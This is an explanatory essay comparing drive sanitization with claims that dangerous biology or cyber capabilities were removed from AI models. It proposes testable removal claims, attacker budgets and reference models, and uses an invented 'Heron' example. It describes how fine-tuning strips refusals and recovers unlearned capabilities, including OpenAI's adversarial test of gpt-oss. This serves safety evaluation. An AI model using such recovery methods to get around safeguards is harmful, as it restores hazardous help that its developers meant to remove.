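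Gutmann has come to much the same view, writing in *Magnetic media destruction question* (2026), a mailing-list thread, that it may now be impossible to get a signal from a platter unless it is moving at the right speed a few nanometers below a read head. A few days later, he wrote that he disposes of his own drives by spending about a minute putting a nail punch through the chips on the controller board and another minute damaging the top platter, then throwing the drive out with the rubbish. He does this to stop a curious person who finds the drive, and accepts that someone with a clean room might try harder.

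None of this rules out a secret ability to recover overwritten data. Some people infer that military and intelligence agencies have one because they destroy drives that held classified data. Feenberg's simpler explanation is that a technician may not know whether an overwriting command covered the whole disk or only one partition, and it is hard for anyone else to check. Smashing the drive with a sledgehammer is easy to do and confirm.

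### What people left on used drives

While security specialists argued about whether microscopes could recover overwritten data, most sellers of used drives hadn't overwritten anything. Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then graduate students at MIT, bought 158 used drives for less than $1,000 from eBay and other sources. They published the results in *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2003). According to MIT News, they found more than 5,000 credit card numbers, along with medical records, company accounts and gigabytes of personal email.

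Of the 158 drives, 129 worked. *Recovered Memories*, an account of the study, reports that only 12 of those, about 9%, had zeros in every sector. Some of the others still had all their files. On others, the owner had deleted documents or reformatted the disk, which leaves most of the contents in place. Garfinkel and Shelat needed no laboratory equipment to recover files. CBS News, in *Haunted By Ghosts Of Hard Drives Past*, reported that 69 drives had recoverable files and 49 had significant personal information.

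In a 2006 presentation, Garfinkel noted that the study "did not determine why the data had been left behind". A seller might not have cared, might have thought that formatting was enough, or might have run an erasure tool that failed. Each of these would need a different remedy, and researchers can't tell from the leftover data which one happened.

Later purchases turned up similar material. Garfinkel went on to buy more than 1,000 drives, and Computerwoche's *Idaho utility hard drives, with data, turn up on eBay* reports that one, from a medical center, held 31,000 credit card numbers. In 2016 the erasure company Blancco bought 200 second-hand drives from eBay and Craigslist. Slashdot's *78% of Resold Drives Still Contain Readable Personal or Business Data* reports that Blancco recovered leftover data from 78% of them, found company data on 11%, and judged that only 10% had been wiped securely.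 Blancco sells erasure products, so it had reason to publish an alarming number, but its 10% is close to the 9% found by Garfinkel and Shelat, who had no product to sell. The two samples are too different to show whether sellers' habits had changed between the two studies.

Even owners who used a wiping tool could leave data behind. Garfinkel and Malan tested a way of wiping deleted files in which a program fills all the free space on a drive with one huge file. They described the technique as widespread but "largely unvalidated". It overwrote the contents of deleted files on three common file systems used by Windows and Mac computers, but not on three used by Linux. In one case it missed as much as 60 megabytes on a 488-megabyte device, or about 12%. A file system is the software that keeps track of where files are, so changing that software could make the technique fail on the same hardware.

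### Why overwriting stopped working on flash storage

Overwriting works on a magnetic disk because the computer can usually send new data to the same physical place as the old data. The flash memory in solid-state drives (SSDs) and USB sticks doesn't allow that. A flash chip stores data in pages and groups them into blocks, typically of 64 to 256 pages. The drive can write to a single page, but writing can only turn ones into zeros. To turn zeros back into ones, the drive has to erase the entire block.

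Erasing a block for every small change would be slow, so the drive writes the new version of a page somewhere else and updates an internal map so that the old address points to the new location. Software called the flash translation layer maintains this map. The old version remains intact until the drive erases its block. The computer has no address for it, but it is still an ordinary digital copy, so an attacker doesn't have to detect a 5% difference in a magnetic signal to recover it.

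For *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, wrote 1,000 small files to an SSD, took it apart and found up to 16 old copies of some of them. They read the chips directly with a device they had built for $1,000, and estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200 and need only moderate skill to build.

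To test an erasure method, the researchers filled a drive with fingerprints, short patterns that each carried a unique sequence number and a checksum. They then applied the method, dismantled the drive, read the raw contents of every chip and counted the remaining fingerprints. The fingerprints' regular structure made them easy to recognize and reassemble, even if the drive had scattered their bytes over several chips. Because the researchers had planted the data themselves, they knew exactly what they would find if the method erased nothing.

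Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough. But one drive still held about 1% of the data, or one gigabyte, after 20 passes. On another, a commercial version of the four-pass DoD wipe removed everything if the researchers had filled the drive in order, but missed one fingerprint if they had filled it in random order. The same software could therefore succeed or fail on the same model of drive, depending on how someone had used the drive beforehand.

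Attempts to wipe a single file went much worse. Wei and colleagues tried 13 published protocols, and none worked in every case. A seven-pass DoD wipe left up to 4.1% of a file on SSDs and up to 8.9% on a USB drive. Gutmann's 35-pass method, designed for the magnetic disks of the early 1990s, left 71.7% of a file on the USB drive. Overwriting an SSD's free space 100 times left at least 79% of the deleted data. The researchers also put seven flash chips through a degausser that could thoroughly erase modern hard drives, and all the data remained.

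In all these cases, people had good reason to trust the procedure on magnetic disks. The earlier tests were done correctly, but their results depended on the computer's ability to reach where the data was stored, and drive makers removed that ability when they switched to flash. Evidence about AI models can become outdated in the same way. If testers fail to recover a capability from one model, and its developer then changes the architecture or training method, the old result is weak evidence about the new model.

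The same caution applies to the 2011 figures. They come from a small number of drives on sale around 2010, so a buyer can't use them to work out how much data an overwrite would miss on a drive made in 2026.

### Commands that reported success

Wei and colleagues also tested the standard built-in erase command on 12 drives:

| Result | Number of drives |
|---|---|
| Drive did not support the command | 4 |
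| Drive encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check | 1 |
| Command erased the data | 4 |
| Command failed unless the drive had recently been reset, and reported the failure | 2 |
| Command reported success, but all the data remained | 1 |

Drive B, in the last row, was still usable and still held its old files. Anyone who plugged it in and looked would have noticed, but an owner who relied on the success message would have sold the drive believing it was empty. NIST later described this gap as the difference between verification and validation.

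Three of the seven drives that Wei and colleagues could check failed, which is a high rate, but the sample is much too small to estimate how common such bugs were. They concluded more narrowly that someone has to test each implementation individually before anyone trusts it. Gutmann had similarly warned in 1996 that some drives, when told to format themselves, might return immediately without doing anything or might only read the disk. He also advised readers to test their overwriting scheme before using it, because a bug in one popular drive caused it to ignore every write under a particular setting. This advice has held up much better than his 35-pass overwriting method, but it received far less attention.

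### Erasure that depends on encryption

The researchers couldn't check one of the drives. It erased itself in less than a second by deleting its encryption key, and taking it apart would not have shown whether the key was gone. Given the bugs they had found in simpler commands, they thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that manufacturers would handle keys correctly. They pointed to a hybrid scheme called SAFE, in which the drive deletes the key and then erases every block. An inspector can then dismantle the drive and confirm at least that the blocks were erased.

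Eight years later, Meijer and van Gastel showed in *Self-encrypting deception* that the doubts about keys were justified. They reverse engineered the firmware (the software built into a drive) of several SSDs that three manufacturers produced between 2014 and 2018. The brands were Crucial, Samsung and SanDisk, according to the Open University of the Netherlands in *Bernard van Gastel presented paper at the IEEE Symposium*. On many models, Meijer and van Gastel could recover all the data without the password or any other secret.

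Researchers found two main kinds of flaw in the hardware encryption of certain SSDs. On some drives, the key that encrypted the data did not depend on the password. The firmware could read the key without the password and only checked the password against a stored value, so an attacker who altered the firmware could skip the check. The other flaw came from the way flash memory handles rewriting. TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* explains that a new drive may store its data key unprotected. When the owner sets a password, the drive writes a protected version of the key, but it may write it to a different place and only mark the old location as unused. An attacker can retrieve the unprotected key until other data overwrites it.

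Meijer and van Gastel tested whether a drive stayed locked, not whether it could erase itself, and the two flaws have different consequences for erasure. If a drive's key is not tied to its password but the drive does replace the key when told to erase, the old data is still unreadable afterwards. But an owner who treats forgetting the password as erasure has not protected the data. The leftover key is worse, because a drive could delete the copy it tracks, accurately report that deletion, and leave an older copy in a spare cell.

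Crucial released corrected firmware for all its affected drives. Samsung did the same for two portable models but advised owners of its EVO drives to use encryption software on their computers instead. Seagate, whose drives the study did not test, told CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, that its self-encrypting drives had "certified mitigations" against the threats. That may be true, but it is a manufacturer's description of its own product, and Meijer and van Gastel had found the flaws in other drives by examining what the firmware did.

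## Writing a removal claim that can be tested

An organization applying NIST's definition of sanitization has to specify the data, the device and how much effort the result withstands. A capability removal claim needs equivalents of all three and a few more details. An inspector knows what an overwritten drive should contain, but nobody knows in advance how a model that never learned virology would answer a question about viruses. A developer also wants the rest of the model to keep working. A testable claim therefore specifies six things: the capability, the exact weights, a reference model, the highest performance allowed after attack, the collateral damage allowed, and the attack budget. The attack budget is the access, computing power, data, skill and time the attacker gets.

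### The capability and the weights

A testable removal claim has to name tasks, stating what the user asks for, what the user already knows, and what counts as a useful answer. A tester can't score "dangerous biology", and developers' own danger thresholds are not much easier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, which concerns significant help to groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" that want weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Even for the lower threshold, CB-1, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes. These thresholds describe real-world outcomes, which depend on the user as much as on the model.

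Whoever writes a removal claim has to choose where the capability ends. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that should "forget" bomb-making has to lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Either choice is defensible, but they lead to different tests. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs the model only to explain the parts they don't understand. A claim that covered writing recipes but not explaining them could be true of a model that would still help that user.

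The claim also has to describe the test. Many studies use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Bogen and colleagues point out that it leaves no room for open-ended reasoning. A developer could use the 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, as a checklist of what to disclose.

The claim needs to identify the weights just as precisely, because the model a developer tests may differ from the one it releases. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and release 16-bit ones. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, rounding cancels any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) gives the example of a weight near 0.0123, where neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning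 moved that weight by 0.00001, the released file would contain the old value. A developer could test the 32-bit weights, find the capability gone, and publish a file missing much of the edit.

The claim should cover the released files, identified by a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files). It should not carry over to the next version by default. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends new tests of the affected components after any material change to the training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release.

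### The reference model

Suppose a model scores 35% on a test of hazardous knowledge after an unlearning run. The score could reflect what remains of the capability, or it could be what any model with good general knowledge of biology would get. To tell which, a tester needs the score of a comparable model trained without the hazardous material.

Yoon and colleagues would ideally have the developer retrain the model from scratch, with the same settings, on everything except that material. Because this is often too expensive for the largest models, they allow a substitute, such as a smaller pair of models or a copy saved before the model was trained on the material, if the developer states what the substitute does and doesn't approximate. They also warn against treating the lowest score as the best. A model that never learned a subject will still try to answer and will sometimes be right,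 so a score well below the reference model's suggests that the developer trained the model to refuse.

One reference model is only one sample, because training involves chance. Bogen and colleagues note that two models trained on the same data can respond quite differently to the same prompt. Several reference models would give a range.

A badly made reference model can also make a poor removal look complete. Bogen and colleagues discuss CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, but it included enough licensed personal photographs, such as those people take at Disney World, for the model to draw a close likeness of him. If CommonCanvas were used as the model that "never learned Mickey Mouse", another model could match it and still be able to draw him. The claim should therefore record what the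 developer left out of the reference model's data and how it searched for that material.

### The pass condition

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, put most of the other parts into one condition. A developer starts with a model θ₀ and edits it into a model θ. The edit passes if both of these hold:

ΔU(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε

max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, over all attacks a in A(B) and all question formats f in F

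In the first line, ΔU is the loss of the abilities that the developer meant to keep. It must not exceed the bound ε.

The second line is easiest to follow from the inside out. An attacker applies an attack *a* to the edited model. "Cast" converts the attacked model into the number format in which people will run it. M_f is the model's score on the target capability when the tester asks questions in format *f*, such as open-ended or multiple choice. The tester repeats this for every format and every attack within the budget B. The highest score must not exceed the threshold τ.

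The claim needs both lines, because a developer could meet the first alone by leaving the model unchanged and the second alone by ruining the model.

The maximum matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. If 19 attacks each brought a model to 25% and a twentieth brought it to 60%, the average would be only 27%. The maximum across question formats matters too, because Proud and Fram found models that refused a direct question but could still pick out the right answer.

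They set their own limits on collateral damage in experiments that tried to remove skill in Perl, a programming language, as a harmless stand-in. The share of problems solved had to fall by less than 0.10 in both Python and Bash, two neighboring languages. The average loss on general text had to rise by less than 0.05 nats, which means the model could give the correct next piece of text about 5% less probability. The first limit is fairly generous, since a model that went from solving 90% of Python problems to 81% would pass despite failing nearly twice as many.

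The condition requires an earlier model, θ₀, for comparison. A developer that filtered its training data has no θ₀, so it would have to measure collateral damage against an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data.

The condition also leaves open how to choose τ. A sensible starting point is the reference model's score after the same attacks. Comparing an attacked model with an untouched reference would be too strict, because an attacker with enough data and computing power can teach the subject to any capable model. Proud and Fram accept for this reason that no edit to the weights can make recovery impossible. Removal means that the edited model gives the attacker no head start, so it is achieved if the edited model and the reference model reach about the same score for the same effort.

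But that alone wouldn't make the model safe, because the reference model might be dangerous too. Yoon and colleagues hold that unlearning should leave alone any capability the reference model has. This makes sense for undoing the effect of data that a company had no right to use, but less sense for preventing a biological attack. A safety claim needs a second limit, based on how much help would be dangerous, and τ should be the lower of the two.

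Nobody can run every attack that a budget permits, so the highest score a tester finds is only a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. Failed attacks therefore cannot prove the claim, though a single success refutes it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar pass rule with some useful safeguards. The developer must fix the thresholds before judging the result. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported, and nobody can turn a failure into a pass by dropping the failed component from the claim. The limits must also hold at several points in time, since later updates can restore what an earlier edit removed.

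### Certified removal

Privacy researchers have a mathematical proof, which looks much stronger than a list of failed attacks. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company may already have trained a model on it. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines what would be required to remove that person's record from the model.

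Because training is partly random, the same data can produce many different models, some more likely than others. The definition compares two ways of arriving at a model: training on all the data and then removing the record, or training without the record in the first place. For every set T of possible models, it requires that

e^(−ε) ≤ P(the edited model is in T) / P(the retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

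This ε is a privacy bound, separate from the collateral damage bound above. If ε is 0, the two procedures are statistically identical. If it is 0.1, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other. Someone who started with even odds on whether the company had ever used the record could then be at most 52.5% sure after studying the finished model. With an ε of 1, which Guo and colleagues used in several experiments, they could be up to 73% sure. A looser version allows a small probability, δ, that the bound fails.

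Being close to the retrained model is not enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model with a separate weight for each record. If removal shrinks a record's weight almost to zero, the edited model is very close to the retrained one, but any nonzero weight still reveals that the record was there. Their method therefore corrects the weights and hides the remaining error under random noise, which the developer has to add during the original training. Each removal uses part of a fixed allowance, and the developer has to retrain once it is used up.

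The method supported more than 10,000 removals on a scene-recognition task, each using over 250 times less computation than retraining. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. The certificate covered only a simple final layer. The large network beneath that layer was trained on public images that nobody had asked to remove.

This is hard to apply to language models partly because the proof requires a convex training problem, roughly one with a single lowest point that training always finds, and training a large neural network is not convex. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one line of later work still relied on assumptions that effectively exclude modern networks. Newer methods avoid some of these assumptions, but their guarantees can be very loose. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), one method's certificate allowed an ε of 100,000 while the audit could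 demonstrate almost no leakage, so the true ε could be anywhere in between.

Better mathematics may solve that problem, but the certificate would still cover the influence of chosen records rather than the model's capabilities. A developer could delete a thousand papers on a pathogen and retrain from scratch, achieving an ε of 0. The new model might still work out much of the papers' content from the textbooks that remained. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it could then state that the unnamed city was Paris. This kind of inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated patterns. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passed a filter.

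In one respect, a capability claim is easier to check than a privacy claim, because a tester can attack the weights and measure what the model can do without knowing its history. A privacy claim depends on that history, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that different datasets can produce exactly the same model, so nobody can prove from the weights alone that a record wasn't used in training. The paper concludes that a company can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it used. In storage terms, such a claim would be verified but not validated.

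### Removing information and suppressing outputs

"Unlearning" can mean removing the effect of particular training data from a model or stopping the model from producing certain outputs, and Bogen and colleagues trace much of the confusion about unlearning to this double meaning. A developer can achieve either aim without the other. A model that refuses to answer can still have the knowledge in its weights, as with Fable 5, and a model trained without any document on a pathogen may still produce the same information by generalizing from other data.

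Retraining without the data is often called the "gold standard" for removal, but it works only for information that someone can find in the training documents. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Excluding the whole curriculum would remove far too much, but excluding less might leave the capability in place. A user can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a document into the conversation. Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not expect a model that can do "everything but X".

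That conclusion is a persuasive warning against guarantees. A measured claim with a stated budget can still be useful, since a developer can make a capability much harder to recover without making recovery impossible.

Yoon and colleagues would go further and reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified set of training data. Under their definition, making a model forget biological weapons isn't unlearning, because someone has to decide what counts as weapons knowledge. The tests they propose matter more for a removal claim than the terminology does.

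Yoon and colleagues illustrate these with a model whose developer trained it, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model. After an unlearning run, the model no longer answers the questions in that dataset. But the solutions may have taught it to reason better about mathematics in general, and a test limited to the original questions would miss that. Yoon and colleagues call this kind of skill a derived capability. They recommend testing for it with new problems, then checking whether harmless further training brings the skill back faster than the same training would in a reference model.

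In biology, too, if a developer uses the same questions to guide the removal and to test it, a good score may show only that the model has stopped answering those questions. The test has to use new tasks that require the same skill.

### Claims about a monitored service

One can object that most of this is unnecessary for a model that never leaves its developer's computers. If users can't get a dangerous answer from the service, what the weights contain may not matter to anyone. Yoon and colleagues agree that keeping a model from answering is often sufficient when the goal is only to control its outputs. Bogen and colleagues suspect that this is what interested parties want in many cases, and think that reasonable but imperfect efforts may satisfy some legal rules.

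Tse and colleagues build the distinction into their framework. They would judge a proprietary model by the system the provider runs, with its refusals and monitoring in place, and an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it. They treat the two differently because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model.

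This is a good reply if the developer makes the narrower claim openly. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's very low CyberGym score with safeguards on would support a claim about Anthropic's service, but not a claim that the company had removed the capability.

A behavioral claim has to name the service, the version of its safeguards and the kinds of access it covers. Tse and colleagues note that customers who can fine-tune a hosted model may override its refusals, so a test of the ordinary chat window would not cover that access. The claim also assumes that nobody steals the weights, and it is no longer enough once the developer publishes them, because it doesn't cover the downloaded model. Publication can follow soon after launch. GLM-5.3's developer first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through a service, and finally released the full weights.

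### A worked example

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model called Heron and announces that "dangerous biology capability has been removed". Heron and all the figures below are invented. The company used unlearning, and it could rewrite the sentence like this:

| Part of the claim | Heron's claim (invented) |
|---|---|
| Capability | Helping someone with an undergraduate biology degree to plan or correct laboratory work on viruses from a named government list, measured on 300 unpublished tasks in three formats |
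| Weights | The 16-bit files released on 1 March, identified by their hashes |
| Reference model | Three models of the same size, trained from scratch with the same settings on data without the documents that a panel of virologists marked as hazardous |
| Highest performance after attack | 38 points in any format |
| Collateral damage | Compared with Heron before unlearning, a loss of at most 2 points in general biology and 4 in vaccine research, and a rise of at most 0.02 nats in loss on ordinary text |
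| Attack budget | Full access to the weights, $50,000 of computing, 20,000 public documents, two engineers experienced in fine-tuning, and six weeks |

The formats need a common scale, because guessing earns 25% on a four-option question and almost nothing on an open one. On the scale used here, 0 points is the score expected from guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

The company chose the 38-point limit by attacking the reference models with the same budget. The highest-scoring one reached 34, and the company added 4 points for chance differences between training runs. The virologists had separately judged that a model scoring below 45 would give this user no meaningful help, so 38 was low enough to serve as the limit. The company published the limit before anyone attacked Heron.

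An outside team then ran the tests and found that collateral damage was within its limits. The scores on the hazardous tasks were:

| Format (invented scores) | Heron before unlearning | Released Heron, no attack | Released Heron, strongest attack | Best reference model, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers | 58 | 17 | 33 | 30 |
| Ranking proposed plans | 61 | 19 | 36 | 32 |
| Four-option questions | 66 | 21 | 41 | 34 |

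The claim fails because Heron reaches 41 on the four-option questions, or about 56% correct, although it stays below 38 in two formats. If the company had published only the scores before and after unlearning, without any attack, its original sentence would have looked well supported.

The company can't now raise the limit to 42. It could improve the removal and have the team test the new weights on fresh tasks, or make a new claim with a smaller attack budget and test that. It could also drop the word "removed" and report the team's finding that two engineers, with $50,000 of computing and six weeks of work, brought Heron back to 41 points on its worst format, compared with 34 for a model that never saw the hazardous documents and 66 for Heron before unlearning.

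## Choosing the attacker the claim must withstand

In the Heron example, two engineers with $50,000 of computing and six weeks of work brought a supposedly removed capability back above its limit. If the company had given its testers one engineer and a weekend, Heron might well have passed. A developer that picks its own attacker can decide much of the result in advance, so a standard needs a rule for choosing one. Evaluators of security products and of drive-wiping services have such rules, which define an attacker by a list of available resources. Most of that list applies to AI models too.

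### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate security products such as smartcards and firewalls. Evaluators who follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) score each attack by its attack potential, meaning the effort someone needs to find a weakness in the product and exploit it. They add up points for five factors, and a harder attack gets more points:

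| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets that only a few people know |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for an attack that needs at least a month of access or 100 samples of the product |
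| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of custom equipment |

Under the scheme, a Basic attacker can carry out attacks worth 9 points or fewer. The higher categories are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13 points), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). The developer states which category the product resists, and a single working attack within that category fails it. For example, a product claimed to resist High attackers fails if an evaluator breaks it with an attack worth 21 points.

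The worked example in Common Criteria is a terminal protected by a PIN. Users choose at least four digits, with no repeats and no simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit PINs. The terminal locks after repeated failures, so an attacker can try about 60 PINs an hour and will need about 42 hours on average. A layman could do this within days, using standard equipment and no inside knowledge. The attack scores 1 point, which is too low even for a Basic rating.

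Evaluators leave motivation out of the sum because it is hard to turn into a probability, although a motivated attacker will usually find more money and skill. An attacker with better equipment may need less time, so evaluators have to consider different combinations of factors and score the one with the lowest total. The five factors are more useful than the point values. Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and open to adjustment for other technologies, so nobody should apply them to AI models as they stand.

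A pass is also very limited evidence about attackers above the chosen category. FMV, the Swedish defense agency that houses the country's certification body, explains that an evaluation against Basic attackers would not cover attacks that need a Moderate attacker or better. The evaluator only has to report leftover weaknesses that an attacker in the next category up could exploit. If an AI developer tested a removal claim against a hobbyist in this way, readers would not learn whether the claim would withstand a well-funded laboratory.

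### Describing the adversary

A company hiring a firm to wipe its drives may find a description of an attacker easier to use than a score. ADISA, a British body that certifies wiping firms, describes three kinds of attacker in the threat matrix of its *ICT Asset Recovery Standard 8.0* (2026). The low threat is a casual or opportunistic person who can mount only unsophisticated attacks. The medium threat is a motivated attacker with a particular target, such as organized criminals, journalists or hackers who use professional methods. The high threat is a government-sponsored organization with unlimited time and resources.

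ADISA also tests erasure products against particular kinds of attacker. According to Blancco's *ADISA certified erasure software*, Test Level 1 covers a casual attacker and a commercial data recovery company. M360's *ADISA Product Claim Certificate* limits the claim further, to Test Level 1 on an iPhone 13 and a Samsung Galaxy S20, each with a stated version of its operating system. A buyer with a different phone can therefore tell that the test didn't cover it.

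Marketing claims tend to omit the attacker a product was tested against. Ziperase (2025) announced that its Mac software had passed Test Level 2, which covers organized criminals, journalists and hackers, and that the software "permanently destroys data beyond recovery". ITRenew (2017) similarly described Test Level 2 as sanitization "beyond forensic recovery". But that level doesn't cover a government with unlimited resources. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by testing against an attacker with modest resources and announcing that a capability is gone.

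Under ADISA's rules, the customer rather than the wiping firm decides which attacker the wipe must withstand. The customer rates the threat, its appetite for risk, the sensitivity and volume of the data, and the impact of a breach. In ADISA's example, medium threat and medium risk appetite give 3 points, and harmless data on an unknown number of drives gives another 3. With a medium business impact, the total of 6 leads to level 2 out of 3, so the customer can use only a firm certified for level 2 or 3. The firm must get the customer to confirm the rating in writing or through ADISA's website.

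This arrangement works because the customer has a lot to lose from a leak. With an AI model, most people at risk from a biological attack are not the developer's customers and have no say in the test. ADISA also measures impact by press coverage, legal action and share price, which would be poor measures of a pandemic's severity. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the minimum attacker for each kind of capability, and a government body seems the most natural choice.

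### What an attacker spends on a model

For a model, the window of opportunity depends mainly on the attacker's access. Someone with a chat account can send requests until the company closes it. A customer with hosted fine-tuning can also change the model's behavior, within limits the company sets. Someone with the weights can do anything to them for as long as they like without anyone noticing. A claim should describe the attacker's access in words before giving any numbers, because access determines which attacks are possible.

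Equipment is mostly computing power, which an attacker can rent. Expertise needs two entries, one for machine learning and one for the subject of the removed capability, since a person who can retrain a model may be unable to tell whether its answers about viruses are correct. Common Criteria reserves its highest expertise score for attacks like this, whose steps need experts in quite different fields. Knowledge of the product means knowing how the developer removed the capability. A tester should probably assume that the attacker knows this, because developers publish papers and their employees change jobs.

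Time carries over from the Common Criteria table with little change, although extra computing can often shorten it. Data has no row in the table, and for models it may matter more than anything else. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably cost about $1 million. The public database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. Anyone copying AlphaFold 2 gets the benefit of that spending for free, but an attacker who needs unpublished measurements may be stuck however much computing they can afford.

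A developer could make a weak removal look strong just by giving the testers poor data. The attack budget should therefore specify whether testers are limited to public documents, can pay experts to write new material, or get the documents that the developer filtered out.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI simulated an attack by a strong adversary. It assumed the adversary had machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on a dangerous subject, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. It also assumed the adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which is sensible because anyone who could would have little need for gpt-oss. The description includes no time limit.

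OpenAI first trained a version of the larger model that almost never refused harmful requests, and found that this need not reduce its general ability. In a separate run, it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser and again training it not to refuse. It trained another version for cybersecurity. It compared the results with those of its own o3 and, on the biology tests, with those of human experts and three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology it used a version of o3 without refusals, so that a refusal wouldn't be mistaken for ignorance.

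In biology, the attacked gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

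In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The improvement on professional-level security puzzles was within the margin of error, and every model scored 0% on attacks across a simulated network unless it got hints. OpenAI estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably couldn't. The number of attempts therefore matters a lot here, though it is easy to leave out when listing an attacker's resources.

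This attacker had more skill and better infrastructure than almost any real attacker would, so the disappointing cyber result is fairly good evidence about that model. But OpenAI described its training data as relatively small and incomplete, and acknowledged that further pretraining, for example on the documents it had filtered out, might have raised the scores. Such pretraining is the first attack that a removal claim should be tested against.

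The closest OpenAI came to testing its data reduction was comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, for which it had not halved the biology material in the same way. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, they performed similarly in biology. OpenAI concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect, though it also suggested that an attacker might gain little by putting the biology data back. The two models differ in other ways, so neither conclusion is certain. OpenAI also tested a near-final version of gpt-oss instead of the released weights, which would be a problem for a claim about those exact weights.

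### Other routes to the same capability

Even after virology has been successfully removed from a model, the model can learn it again from textbooks and papers, as could a model that never had it. Data wiped properly from a drive is different, because without a copy nobody knows what to put back. A developer can therefore only hope to make learning the removed material sufficiently onerous, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts it.

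How expensive recovery must be depends on what else the attacker could do. Suppose recovering a capability from a new model costs *R*, and the cheapest other way to get it costs *A*. Releasing the model saves an attacker *A* − *R* if recovery is cheaper, and nothing if it isn't. If recovery from Heron costs $50,000 and an attacker can get the same performance from an older open-weight model for $20,000, withholding Heron's weights protects nobody. If the cheapest alternative costs $400,000, releasing Heron cuts the price by $350,000 and could let many more people afford the capability.

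OpenAI relied in part on this argument from marginal risk. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. If anything, the comparison overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave extra training only to its own model and so probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the others.

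The marginal comparison is separate from the truth of a removal claim. The existence of other dangerous models doesn't make the statement "we removed this capability" any truer. Even when the statement is true, the marginal question remains, because an attacker might find it cheaper to add virology knowledge to a very capable model trained on perfectly filtered data than to improve an older model that already has some.

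A larger difficulty is that each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. Suppose the best open model scores 30 on the scale used for Heron, where virologists judged that a model below 45 gives no meaningful help. Four developers then release models one after another, each scoring 4 points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase over what was already available, but together they raise the best score to 46. OpenAI warned in its own study that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any single large step.

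The risk is near-term. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its closed products as "High" in biology. On those estimates, open models would have reached a similar level in the first half of 2026 or soon after.

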